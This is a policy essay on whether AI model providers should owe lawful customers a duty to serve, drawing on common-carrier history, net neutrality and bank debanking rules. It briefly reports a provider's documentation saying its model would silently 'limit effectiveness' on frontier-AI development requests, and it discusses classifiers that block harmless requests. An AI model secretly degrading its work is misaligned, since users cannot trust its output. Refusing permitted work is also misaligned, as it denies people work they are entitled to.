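# Should AI Model Providers Have a Duty to Serve Lawful Users and Industries?

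## What it means for an AI company to refuse a customer

Companies that develop large AI models decide whom they will serve and for what purposes. They enforce these decisions through contracts, reviews of customers' accounts, and the training of their models. Most businesses have wide freedom to choose their customers, but the law has long required railways and telephone companies to serve the public, and in some places it limits a bank's reasons for turning customers away. The question is whether the law should similarly limit AI companies when a customer is lawful but unpopular.

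Suppose a licensed gun retailer wants to use an AI model for routine work, tracking stock and writing advertising copy for rifles, safes and cleaning kits. The business and both uses are legal, but an AI company turns the shop away. Before asking whether the law should allow that, we need to know how the shop was buying and what the company did, since "turning the shop away" can mean several different acts.

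### How companies sell access to a model

A model provider is a company that develops an AI model and sells access to it, either through its own products, such as the chat service ChatGPT, or to other software makers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that a chat service combines an application with an underlying model, and that providers also sell access to the model separately. Customers get this access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Start-ups buy access because developing their own model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

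Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell other developers' models. Their agreements with the developers often restrict how the models can be used, but Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, could not determine how much those agreements differ from the developers' published rules.

The gun shop would probably use a model less directly, through stock-control software with an AI feature that sends requests to the model. The model's provider has no contract with the shop, and the owner may not know which provider it is. The software company OmbuLabs warns in *When Your AI Provider Says No*, an account of its own dependence on AI, that for most tools the provider's name does not appear on the invoice.

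Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing permission, so no one can switch it off remotely. Some popular open-weight models still come with licences, and Ramzanali and Rajan note that a developer could use licence terms to discriminate.

### Four kinds of refusal

The bluntest kind of refusal is customer exclusion, in which the provider will not sell to a particular buyer, whatever the buyer means to do. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract supplying its models to Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* based the objection on the new owner, citing past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's businesses, and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI did not exclude the people who use Cursor. OmbuLabs reports that OpenAI's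 help pages listed other ways to keep using its models inside Cursor, including a developer's own API key or a cloud reseller.

In *Deplatforming*, a history of exclusion from essential services in American law, Sitaraman calls this kind of refusal an entity ban and contrasts it with a conduct ban. An innkeeper could turn away a known thief even when the thief was not stealing (an entity ban), but could turn away a drunk traveller only while the traveller was drunk (a conduct ban).

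A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is the set of contract terms that set out who may use a model and for what. Its bans are written as limits on what any customer may do, but they effectively exclude a business whose whole trade is banned. Klyman's review of 30 developers' policies found several that would exclude whole industries, including weapons makers. The published policy is also an unreliable guide to who gets served, because a firm in a forbidden industry may negotiate a private contract. Some customers, especially governments, seek an "any lawful use" term, which lets them use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the provider's policy. The policy can also change after a customer signs, because contracts often leave the list of restricted uses to a separate document that the provider can rewrite at any time without the customer's agreement, as TechTarget's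 *Business vs. provider* explains.

In a model refusal, the model declines a single request while the customer's account stays open. Providers either train the model to decline or run a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks certain requests or answers. Klyman observes that the rules governing a model's behaviour go well beyond the usage policy. For instance, developers train models to be polite without forbidding users to write rude things. A model may therefore decline work that the contract allows, even if nobody at the company has made a decision about an industry such as gun shops.

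Customers can find it hard to tell why a request was blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for one of the company's most capable models, explains that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Those checks concern hacking, biology and the copying or building of AI models. They don't concern firearms, but a check on firearms could work the same way. The number of refusals also depends on how the company tunes its classifiers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that one revision cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%.

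The last kind is degraded service, in which the customer gets an answer, but from a weaker model or more slowly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests that its classifiers flagged. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless. A provider can also use vetted access, giving a more capable or less restricted model only to users it has identified and approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply to use it in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

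A provider can give a customer worse service without announcing it or changing the advertised price. It can move the customer further back in the queue, lower their cap on requests or supply an older version of the model, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition law. The customer may have no way of telling, as an episode in June 2026 showed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described a passage in Anthropic's technical documentation saying that the model would "limit effectiveness", without notifying the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible.

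There is no sharp line between a model refusing a request and a company providing degraded service. Anthropic's chat products send a request blocked on Fable 5 to a weaker model by default and notify the user. Through the API, the same request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback.

### Why a rule against one kind can miss the others

An AI company can refuse a customer in several ways, and a law that forbids one may leave the others open. If a legislature forbids AI companies to close the accounts of lawful businesses, a gun shop keeps its account, but the model can still decline to write its rifle advertisement. If the legislature also forbids industry bans in usage policies, the provider can delete its clause about firearms without retraining the model. A further rule that no model may decline a lawful request would get the advertisement written, but the provider could still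 use last year's model or put gun shops at the back of the queue. Sitaraman notes that a business can also get rid of an unwanted customer by charging an outrageous fee, which is partly why older duties to serve came with rate regulation.

A gun shop that gets its AI through stock-control software can lose access without the provider refusing anyone. The software maker may drop gun shops to stay within the provider's usage policy, and a rule about how providers treat their own customers would then give the shop no complaint against either company. Providers can also directly restrict the people and companies that use their models through a customer's product. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had curtailed use of its models through Cursor by xAI, Musk's AI company.

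A rule broad enough to close all these gaps would also cover many actions that few people object to, such as slowing service to a known spammer or cutting off a criminal group.

### Five families of fair access duty

A fair access duty is any legal duty that limits a company's freedom to refuse lawful customers or uses. The duties that lawmakers might borrow for AI fall into five families:

- Common carriage obliges a business to serve all comers on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
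- Bank-style access obliges a company to judge each customer on its own measured risk, and not on its politics or its line of business.
- Public accommodations law forbids businesses open to the public to discriminate on listed grounds, such as race or religion, and leaves other grounds for refusal alone.
- Competition-based neutrality obliges a provider to treat similarly situated customers alike in access, price and quality, even where some of them compete with the provider.
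- A procedural duty leaves the provider free to refuse, provided that it gives notice, reasons and a chance to appeal.

Common carriage is the broadest and vaguest of these. In a personal blog post, *LLMs should be common carriers*, vrypan (2026) proposes a simple version in which providers may charge what the market will bear, but paying customers may use the output for any lawful purpose. Reid (2024) traces the doctrine through American telecommunications law, finds that its meaning has changed with the technology and the period, and calls it "an attractive nuisance for policymakers and judges".

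The banking model grew out of complaints about debanking, in which banks close or refuse accounts, allegedly for political or reputational reasons. *Federal and state efforts intensify focus on debanking*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US executive order of August 2025 calls for "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" of customers. The order treats a customer's political beliefs, religious beliefs, and lawful business activities as suspect grounds for refusal. The last of these matters most to businesses such as gun shops.

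Procedural duties would change current practice. In the 2023 index that Klyman draws on, only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when enforcing their policies. *The Inference Bottleneck: A Formal Model of Vertical Foreclosure in AI Markets* (2026), a sequel to the competition paper, proposes requiring large providers that reserve better models for some classes of customer to publish their reasons before enforcing the restriction.

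### Four questions to ask of any access rule

The names of these families reveal little about what a law requires. Two laws both called "common carriage" may bind different companies and permit different refusals. The substance of any such law lies in who is bound, which refusals are barred, what exceptions exist, and who decides.

Sitaraman's main historical finding is that the American duty to serve was never absolute. Carriers and utilities could refuse people who did not pay, people they had no room for, and people who endangered others. Courts and legislatures argued about which refusals were reasonable and who got to decide.

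The draft statute that Ramzanali and Rajan append to their paper would bind anyone who offers a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It would bar "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and access to versions. It would not require service to companies controlled by foreign adversaries or on federal sanctions lists, and Ramzanali and Rajan also want providers to have room to act against fraud and other illegal activity. They leave open who would enforce the statute, suggesting the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or some other agency.

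For the gun shop, much would depend on how "similarly situated" is interpreted. A provider that refuses every gun shop treats them all alike, so the owner would have to argue that a gun shop is similarly situated to a hardware shop. The outcome might well vary with the agency or court that heard the argument.

### The case for a duty and the case against

The case for a duty is that businesses may come to depend on AI models. If models become a general input to business, companies without them will compete at a serious disadvantage. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) compares access to them with access to electricity, and Ramzanali and Wheeler already call them essential infrastructure controlled by a handful of companies. On this view, legislatures decide which trades are lawful and answer to voters for it. A provider that refuses a lawful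 gun shop imposes a penalty that no legislature enacted, and if the other large providers also refuse, the shop has no comparable alternative. A court ruling quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, states the old principle: "Common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals." Refusals could also spread beyond one trade. An opinion article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, lists gun rights groups, religious schools and political campaigns among those that might be refused next.

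Opponents of a duty to serve argue that a model composes a shop's advertisement, whereas a telephone company only carries the shop's words, so a duty to serve comes close to a duty to write. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, which argues against government control of models' views, holds that developers should make their own editorial choices and users should pick the model that suits them. A shop that one provider refuses can try another. A company that had to defend each refusal might also release its best models later, or to fewer people. Anthropic argues that the same question about software flaws or viruses may be valuable from a professional and dangerous from an attacker, and it chose broad safeguards, despite their false alarms, so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Finally, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains, courts denied telegraph and telephone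 companies the power to judge their customers' conduct, and for that reason did not hold them responsible for it. A government that expects AI companies to prevent misuse cannot easily free them from responsibility in the same way.

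## Duties to serve the public, from inns to broadband

Telegraph and telephone companies inherited their duty to serve from older trades. From the Middle Ages, English courts required ferrymen, millers, blacksmiths and innkeepers to serve anyone who asked, and lawyers called these trades the public callings. In *Jackson v. Rogers* (1683), the leading case in Sitaraman's history, the court held that a customer could sue a carrier who refused his goods, just as a traveller could sue an innkeeper who turned him away or a smith who would not shoe his horse. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* (2024) that courts worried about travellers, who were at the mercy of whoever housed them or carried their goods. Over time most of the callings lost these special duties, but carriers and innkeepers kept them.

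### Railways and telephones

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 wrote the duty into federal law for American railways. It forbade them to give any customer an "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage". Because the Act banned only unreasonable preferences, the Supreme Court held in 1892 that railways could treat customers differently for a fair reason, such as by setting separate wholesale and retail rates. Congress extended the Act to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 moved those companies to a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 202 of that Act forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination".

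Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, breaks the modern test under section 202 into three steps. The customer must show that the company sold a "like" service to someone else, and that the terms were different. The company can then try to justify the difference as reasonable. Telephone companies have won many of these cases. Courts have let them sell internet access to some customers but not others, treat customers in different states differently, and offer customised packages. If Congress put AI companies under the same section, a gun shop that was refused service would win only if the agency or court found the provider's reason unreasonable.

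### Net neutrality and the 2025 ruling

Net neutrality is the principle that a company selling internet access should carry all lawful traffic alike. The FCC's power to impose it depends on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Companies selling a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, but the FCC may not treat a company as a common carrier for selling an "information service".

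The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) recounts the FCC's repeated changes to how it classified broadband. For almost twenty years, the FCC treated internet access as an information service. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2018 and restored it in 2024, each time under appointees of a new president or a different party. The 2024 order, which judges suspended, banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and charging more for priority delivery, according to MediaPost's *Court Extends Block On Open Internet Rules*.

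On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. The decision was unanimous, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*. Another appeals court had upheld the contradictory 2015 and 2018 orders because judges then deferred to an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so the three Sixth Circuit judges looked for the best reading themselves. They held that broadband companies sell an information service because they give customers the ability to acquire, store and use data.

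In March 2025 the full court declined to rehear the case, according to *In re*, Law360's log of the litigation. In August the public interest groups that had lost said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concluded that the FCC would generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acted.

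An AI company has a stronger argument than a broadband company that it is not a common carrier. The 1996 Act defines an information service as a capability for, among other things, "generating" and "transforming" information, which describes a chat service well. The FCC almost certainly could not apply section 202 to model providers by reinterpreting the current Act, so Congress would have to pass a new law and specify which companies it covers. If the law left that unclear, a gun shop might wait years for the courts to decide whether it had any rights under it.

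### Four reasons for the duty, tried on a model provider

Lawyers have given at least four reasons for requiring some businesses, but not others, to serve everyone. The business may have a monopoly, provide something people cannot do without, hold itself out as open to all, or have received special privileges from the state.

Monopoly explains past law poorly, though it is the most intuitive of these because a customer refused by a monopolist has nowhere else to go. Reid notes that carriers with competitors have routinely had the duty, while dominant eyeglass sellers and office supply chains have not. Several companies sell capable AI models, so a monopoly argument for the gun shop would depend on all the large ones refusing it together. Bruce Wyman's 1911 treatise on public service companies used a looser test, under which a firm could be a virtual monopoly in its particular setting. That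 might fit a provider whose customer has built its software around one model and can't switch quickly. It might also fit a provider that alone sells some advanced capability, though the provider's safety reasons for choosing its customers may be strongest in that case.

Necessity entered American law through *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), in which the Supreme Court allowed regulation of property devoted "to a use in which the public has an interest". Ray blames this phrase for a century and a half of confusion, and Reid reports that judges and scholars on all sides have given up on it because it could cover almost any business. Sitaraman instead uses necessity to decide how hard it should be to cut off a customer. Massachusetts utilities, for example, may not shut off the service that heats a home between November 15 and March 15. A gun shop without an AI model is at a disadvantage to its rivals,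 but the loss does not threaten anyone's safety. AI for business looks less like home heating than like transport or banking, which Sitaraman calls commercial services. Legislatures have often imposed a duty to serve on those services because fair access helps trade grow.

The law treated an innkeeper's sign as an invitation to the public and required the innkeeper to honor it. Chat services seem to make much the same invitation, since they are open to nearly anyone who accepts the terms. Reid points out that the test of holding oneself out to the public is circular, because a company that turns some people away no longer meets it and so escapes the rule against turning people away.

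The 2015 net neutrality order had this weakness. It covered companies that offered access to "all or substantially all Internet endpoints". Judge Sri Srinivasan, defending the order in 2017, accepted that it would not cover a company that clearly told customers it was selling a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then on the same court, replied that this left only a ban on false advertising. Reid concedes that the loophole mattered little in practice, because customers expect to reach the whole internet and no provider had publicly said it wanted to sell them less. AI companies, by contrast, already publish usage policies and train their models to decline requests, so they could use the loophole without changing what they sell.

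Sitaraman answers that written terms never used to cancel the duty to serve. In 1858 a Wisconsin shopkeeper wanted gas for lighting but refused to accept the local gas monopoly's conditions. The state's supreme court agreed that the company could set conditions, then examined whether each one was reasonable. Under that approach, an AI company could keep its usage policy, but a court could strike out the clause on firearms. Ray's version of the test is less help to the gun shop, because holding out matters only when a business carries people or physical goods, or lodges travellers, and a model provider does neither.

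The last ground for the duty is privilege granted by the state. Railways used eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use, and other companies received legal monopolies or public money. Ray treats this as a bargain in which the company accepts public power and must serve the public in return. In Ray's view, internet providers owe the duty on this ground, however the 1996 Act classifies them. A company needs no such privilege to train a model and sell access to it, though one that took public money for its data centres would come closer to Ray's bargain. The law professor Adam Candeub, whose arguments Reid describes, also counts intellectual property as a government-granted monopoly, but on that view most software companies would have made the same bargain.

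Model providers do not clearly qualify as common carriers today under any of the old tests, but a legislature may still find monopoly and necessity good reasons to impose a duty to serve.

### How companies with a duty to serve could still refuse

A new duty would need exceptions, as the old one did. Sitaraman calls the American practice "reasonable deplatforming". Companies often had to follow a fair procedure when they excluded someone.

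In a 1909 case, Iowa's supreme court upheld a telephone company's decision to cut off a subscriber who kept breaking into neighbours' calls on a shared line, sometimes with indecent language. The court said a company that had not published rules in advance should first warn the customer and allow "an opportunity to mend his ways", because the telephone had become so important to business and social life. The company had given that warning.

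Illegal gambling led to a different procedure. Bookmakers relied on telegraph and telephone lines for racing information. Federal law now requires a carrier to end service, after giving the customer reasonable notice, when a law enforcement agency notifies it that the customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The agency makes the accusation, so the company doesn't have to judge its customer's business. Courts were warier when a company acted on its own guess. In 1945, a New York court held that a telephone company could not refuse service on "mere suspicion" of illegal use, or because of a customer's illegal conduct unrelated to the telephone.

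An 1857 railway treatise said that a railway could not refuse a passenger because of personal dislike, political or religious affiliation, or occupation, among other grounds. In 1880 a federal judge told a jury that a carrier must take "good, bad, and indifferent" passengers as long as they behaved properly on the journey. Under the treatise's rule, a railway could not turn away a gun dealer because of his trade, but it could refuse to carry his gunpowder, because railways could refuse explosives from anyone. A similar rule for AI would protect a gun dealer's account and let the provider decline particular requests that it could show to be dangerous.

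The provider would also have to show that a refusal was necessary for safety. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated pipelines as well as railways, heard a complaint about a pipeline company that accepted oil only in large batches. The company argued that small batches would mix and spoil. The commission noted that the same interests controlled both the pipeline and its biggest shipper, examined the company's arguments, and rejected them as unpersuasive or as a pretext. A regulator of AI companies would need enough technical knowledge to judge their safety claims in the same way.

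A standard of reasonableness may also fail to protect unpopular customers when they most need it. In 1859 an Ohio court ruled against a city railway that had excluded a woman because of her complexion. Within a few decades Southern states were requiring segregation, and Tennessee and Delaware had abolished their public accommodations laws. Sitaraman doubts that any legal design can withstand for long a view that dominates society.

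### Reid's objection

Reid argues that the meaning of common carriage has shifted so much that no one can derive the right rule for a new technology from it. People who appeal to it conflate three questions: which companies are carriers, what rules carriers must follow, and how far constitutional free speech protections limit those rules.

Who counts as a common carrier, and what the law requires of one, have both varied. Since 1887, common carriers have mostly been the companies that Congress or a state legislature named. An 1848 New York law made telegraph companies send messages in the order they arrived, but let news of public interest sent to newspapers go first. One federal court held in 1940 that a telegraph company had to transmit defamatory messages, while others held companies liable for knowingly sending them. So a rule that AI companies be treated like common carriers would leave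 many questions open, including whether a model must draft a libel.

Reid would have lawmakers first identify which refusals do serious damage, and at which point in the technology, and then write rules for those. If the only internet company in town refuses to connect dog owners, they lose the internet altogether, whereas a discussion forum for cat lovers that bans pictures of dogs does them very little harm.

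A supporter of a duty can answer this in two ways. One is to argue that the doctrine is more orderly than Reid allows. Ray finds two clear tests in it, whether a business carries people or goods and whether it has accepted public privileges, and Sitaraman finds much the same reasons for exclusion across industries. But Ray's tests leave out social media platforms and, by the same reasoning, would leave out model providers, so this argument is awkward for someone who wants the duty to cover them.

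It is better to accept most of Reid's argument. A legislature can give AI companies a duty to serve without proving that they are already common carriers, as Congress did with telephone companies in 1910. Reid grants that monopoly power is a "compelling policy justification" for such rules, even though it is a poor guide to who counts as a carrier. The legislature can then borrow tested clauses from the old cases, such as those requiring a warning before a cut-off and an inquiry into pretext. The argument for imposing the duty at all has to rest on evidence about AI markets and the harm that refusals do.

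### Carrying a message and composing one

A statute of that kind would still have to address the objection that a model composes text rather than just carrying it, as a telephone line does. The 1996 Act defines telecommunications as the transmission of information "without change in the form or content", and a telephone company can connect a call without understanding what is said. By contrast, a model provider's training choices help to shape the gun shop's advertisement. That raises a free speech question, which courts have so far considered mainly in cases about social media.

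The difference in skill seems to matter more. A telephone connects someone planning a poisoning to another person, who may not know how to help or be willing to, whereas a capable model might supply the knowledge itself. Many of the carriers' grounds for refusal concerned danger to the service and its users, from gunpowder to thieves and drunks, and sometimes carriers had to refuse. A Massachusetts court held in 1939 that a streetcar company could be liable for carrying a visibly belligerent drunk who pushed another passenger and broke her leg. If a streetcar company could be liable for harm one passenger did to another, it is hard to see why a model provider should have to write dangerous instructions for anyone who pays.

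Supporters can cite the blacksmith to show that supplying skill did not exempt a trade from the duty. Most travellers could not shoe a horse themselves, and the smith had to do it for all comers. But a smith did roughly the same job for every customer, and any danger lay in what the rider did afterwards, whereas what a model does depends on the request. The provider is in much the same position as the smith when the gun shop asks for a stock list or copy about cleaning kits, which the shop could have produced without it. When a customer asks for help making a pathogen more contagious, lack of skill may be the main thing preventing the harm, and nothing in the history of carriers resembles a duty to supply that skill.

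## Bank account access, from Operation Choke Point to 2026

Most of the recent American argument about refusing lawful businesses has concerned banks. A gun shop without a bank account can hardly take card payments or pay its staff. Since 2013, regulators, legislatures and courts have tried several remedies for two separate problems: officials pressing banks to drop customers, and banks dropping customers by choice.

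### Pressure from officials

From 2013 to 2017 the US Department of Justice ran Operation Choke Point, which sought to discourage banks from serving certain businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency’s Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021). Prosecutors reasoned that a fraudulent merchant needs a bank to take money from its victims' accounts, so they investigated banks and payment companies as well as merchants. It was cheaper for a bank to drop a whole industry than to check which firms in it were honest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had earlier published a list of high-risk merchant types that included sellers of firearms and ammunition.

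A group of payday lenders, who make short-term, high-interest loans, sued the regulators. The FDIC settled in 2019. The lenders dropped their claims against the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, which said it had taken no part in the operation.

The Supreme Court considered a more direct kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks. After the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged the companies she supervised to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also privately offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation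 of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress its speech.

The First Amendment restrains the government, so the wrong in that case was Vullo's. An insurer that dropped the NRA on its own after the Parkland shooting would not have violated the Constitution. A ruling against the official also does not require any company to take the customer back. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

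### Banks' own rules against industries

Some banks adopted gun policies on their own after the Parkland school shooting. In March 2018 Citigroup announced that retailers it did business with must not sell guns to people under 21 or to anyone who had not passed a background check. Bank of America said soon afterwards that it would stop lending to companies that made military-style firearms for civilians. Citigroup withdrew its policy in June 2025.

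Banks also restricted many industries other than firearms. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks, covering policies in force between 2020 and 2023. Most of the nine restricted services for Arctic drilling, coal and private prisons. The OCC also found restrictions on payday lenders, tobacco and e-cigarette firms, adult entertainment, political campaigns and digital assets. Several of these categories also appeared in AI companies' early usage policies. One bank said it restricted "activities that, while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Another would deal with gun makers and retailers only if they followed what it considered best practice in selling firearms.

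The OCC counted as a restriction any policy that required extra review or senior approval, so its list includes industries that a bank would still serve after a longer wait. Banks often attributed their limits on digital assets to financial crime, an ordinary banking concern, but the documents on firearms cite "polarizing" public opinion. Concern about public opinion falls under reputation risk, the risk that serving a customer will damage a company's standing, apart from any financial or legal risk.

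### The OCC's rule of January 2021

In November 2020 the OCC proposed to stop large banks from refusing customers in this way. Its examples spanned American politics, including family planning organisations, oil companies and private prisons. The OCC based the proposal on its statutory mission, which includes assuring "fair access to financial services". The Congressional Research Service doubted that this brief clause could support such a significant rule.

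The rule covered OCC-supervised banks with the power to raise the price a customer paid for a service, or to significantly impede one customer's business in favour of another's. The OCC presumed that any bank with more than $100 billion in assets had this power unless the bank proved otherwise. The OCC estimated that banks of that size held about 55% of the assets and deposits of all American banks.

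Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2021) lists three duties in the final version. A covered bank had to offer each of its services to everyone in the area it served "on proportionally equal terms". It could refuse a person only for failing to meet "quantitative, impartial risk-based standards" the bank had set in advance, and it had to quantify and document the failure. It also could not coordinate refusals with others. The OCC dropped a fourth duty, which would have depended on how a refusal affected the customer's ability to compete.

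Suppose the gun shop wanted a loan from one of these banks, and the bank already required small retailers to earn a certain multiple of their loan repayments. If the shop met that standard, it would get the loan on the same terms as a hardware shop with the same accounts. If it fell short, the bank could refuse, provided that it kept a record of the figures. The shop's trade would matter only so far as it affected those figures, so the owner would not have to argue that gun shops resemble hardware shops. A bank that made no loans to small retailers would not have to start, since the OCC (2021) left banks free to decide which services to offer and where.

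The bank chose its own standards, and the OCC checked whether it had followed them. The agency said banks "must do their homework and be able to show the work" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2021).

The rule was weakest on reputation risk. Banks could still consider it, as long as they assessed it by quantitative and impartial standards. But if a large pension fund threatened to withdraw its deposits unless a bank dropped gun shops, the bank could calculate the damage precisely in dollars. The rule did not make clear whether that counted as a measured risk of serving gun shops or as a third party's prejudice.

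Of 35,700 public comments, 31,290 opposed the rule, including those from bank trade associations. Many objected to its reliance on numbers. The OCC finished the rule on January 14, 2021, acting comptroller Brian Brooks's last day in office and, according to American Banker's *OCC finalizes rule punishing banks that cut service to certain sectors*, ten days after the comment period closed. Two weeks later, under the new Biden administration, the OCC paused publication, and the rule never took effect.

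Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 took up the idea, passing laws against refusing financial services on political or similar grounds. Florida's law repeats the OCC's demand for quantitative, impartial and risk-based standards. Critics argue that the state laws conflict with anti-money-laundering rules and with federal authority over national banks.

### The European right to a basic account

The European Union has chosen a much narrower duty. Under its Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, anyone legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, can open a basic account for deposits, withdrawals and ordinary payments. Each member state must ensure that enough banks offer these accounts. A bank must refuse if opening the account would breach the rules on money laundering, and a state may let banks refuse someone who already has an account in the country.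 The bank must decide within ten business days and give its reasons for any refusal in writing, unless disclosing them would breach the law.

This right belongs to consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A gun shop's owner could use it to get an account for household bills, but not one for the shop. It does not include a right to borrow. A legislature mainly worried about people being shut out of ordinary life can copy the directive without taking a position on the coal or firearms industries. Copying it also avoids most of the argument over measuring risk, because a basic account with no overdraft exposes the bank to little loss.

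### The executive order of August 2025

President Trump returned to the question with an executive order on August 7, 2025. *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" to include refusing customers, or offering them worse terms, because of their political or religious beliefs or because of lawful business activities that the company "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The definition covers more companies than the 2021 rule did, since it extends to credit unions and other financial companies of any size. It also depends on the company's motive. A bank that turned away a gun shop through disorganisation might have broken the 2021 rule, because it would have had no figures to show, but it would not fall within the order's definition.

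The order gave regulators 180 days to take reputation risk out of their guidance and 120 days to start finding banks with offending policies. It gives refused customers no right to sue. Regulators can fine a bank only if it has broken an existing law, and existing law is poorly suited to the problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the order cites, forbids lenders to discriminate by religion but not by politics. In FinRegRag's *Four Arguments that Might Justify “Fair-Access” Laws (Pt. 3)*, Brian Knight, a scholar of financial regulation, recounts that Congress considered adding political affiliation in the 1970s. Nearly everyone, including the American Bankers Association, agreed that such discrimination would be wrong, but Congress left it out of the law because people at the time believed it never happened. A regulator who proves a political refusal today may therefore have to rely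 on general bans on unfair or deceptive practices, such as section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

The OCC has mostly used other powers. In September 2025 it announced that it would consider debanking when reviewing banks' licence applications and rating their service to local communities. This may worry a bank that needs the OCC's approval to expand more than a fine would. On April 7, 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule removing reputation risk from its supervision of banks. As proposed the previous October, the rule would also forbid the OCC and the FDIC to push a bank into closing an account because of the customer's views. The rule addresses the problem in Operation Choke Point and *Vullo* because it restrains regulators, but it doesn't stop a bank from refusing gun shops because the bank itself dislikes them.

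Other agencies have joined in. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees bank loans, ordered its lenders to stop debanking and report on their compliance, according to ICBA, the trade body for community banks. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reported in June that federal prosecutors had sought account closure data from banks. In October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also moved against debanking, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warned that this could exceed the bureau's authority and break its promise to avoid novel legal theories.

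### Capital One and the Trump Organization

A test of motive requires establishing why a bank closed an account, and a lawsuit by the president's family business shows how hard that can be. In mid-2021, a few months after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Capital One closed more than 300 accounts belonging to the Trump Organization and related companies, including a winery and a golf course developer. The companies sued in March 2025, alleging that the bank had acted for political reasons.

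Capital One denies this. Michigan Public's *Capital One says it closed Trump Organization accounts over money-laundering concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the bank, its anti-money-laundering team made the decision after "months of analysis and a careful review". The bank claims the transactions resembled patterns that banks should watch for under federal guidance, according to Banking Dive. It has never accused the Trump Organization of laundering money. The Trump companies call the bank's explanation a cover story and say they could have explained the transactions if anyone had asked.

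The known facts fit both explanations. The closures came several months after January 6, which left time either to conduct a genuine review or to construct a pretext. Capital One did not publicise its decision and, Fortune reported, argued in court that it had no reason to make a political statement, but a bank could equally want to drop an embarrassing customer quietly. The filings suggest that the bank gave the companies no chance to answer its concerns, which looks suspicious, though the bank says secrecy law would have barred it from disclosing its findings. Both motives could also have played a part, if the attack on the Capitol led someone to look harder at accounts that did contain odd transactions.

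So far the court has not needed to choose. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Suit Against Capital One Dismissed But Can Be Refiled (2)* (2026) reports that Judge Roy Altman, a Trump appointee, dismissed the complaint as "deficient" in March 2026. The contract let Capital One close any account "at any time, for any or no reason and without notice", and he ruled that courts generally cannot second-guess a bank's reasons under such a clause. According to American Banker's *Judge tosses Trump's Capital One debanking suit, for now*, he allowed the companies to gather evidence for 90 days and refile. They filed a new complaint in July, with a blacked-out section headed "January 6, 2021: The Political Trigger". On July 31 the bank asked the judge to dismiss it for good. Law360's *Trump Says Capital One Accounts Case Shouldn't Be Tossed* reports that the Trump side has opposed the request.

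The 2021 rule would have been easier to apply. An OCC examiner could have read the confidential file and checked whether these accounts had failed a standard that Capital One wrote down beforehand, without guessing what anyone at the bank was thinking. The examiner would still have needed some judgement, because no formula determines when a pattern of payments is suspicious enough to justify closing an account.

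### How common political closures are

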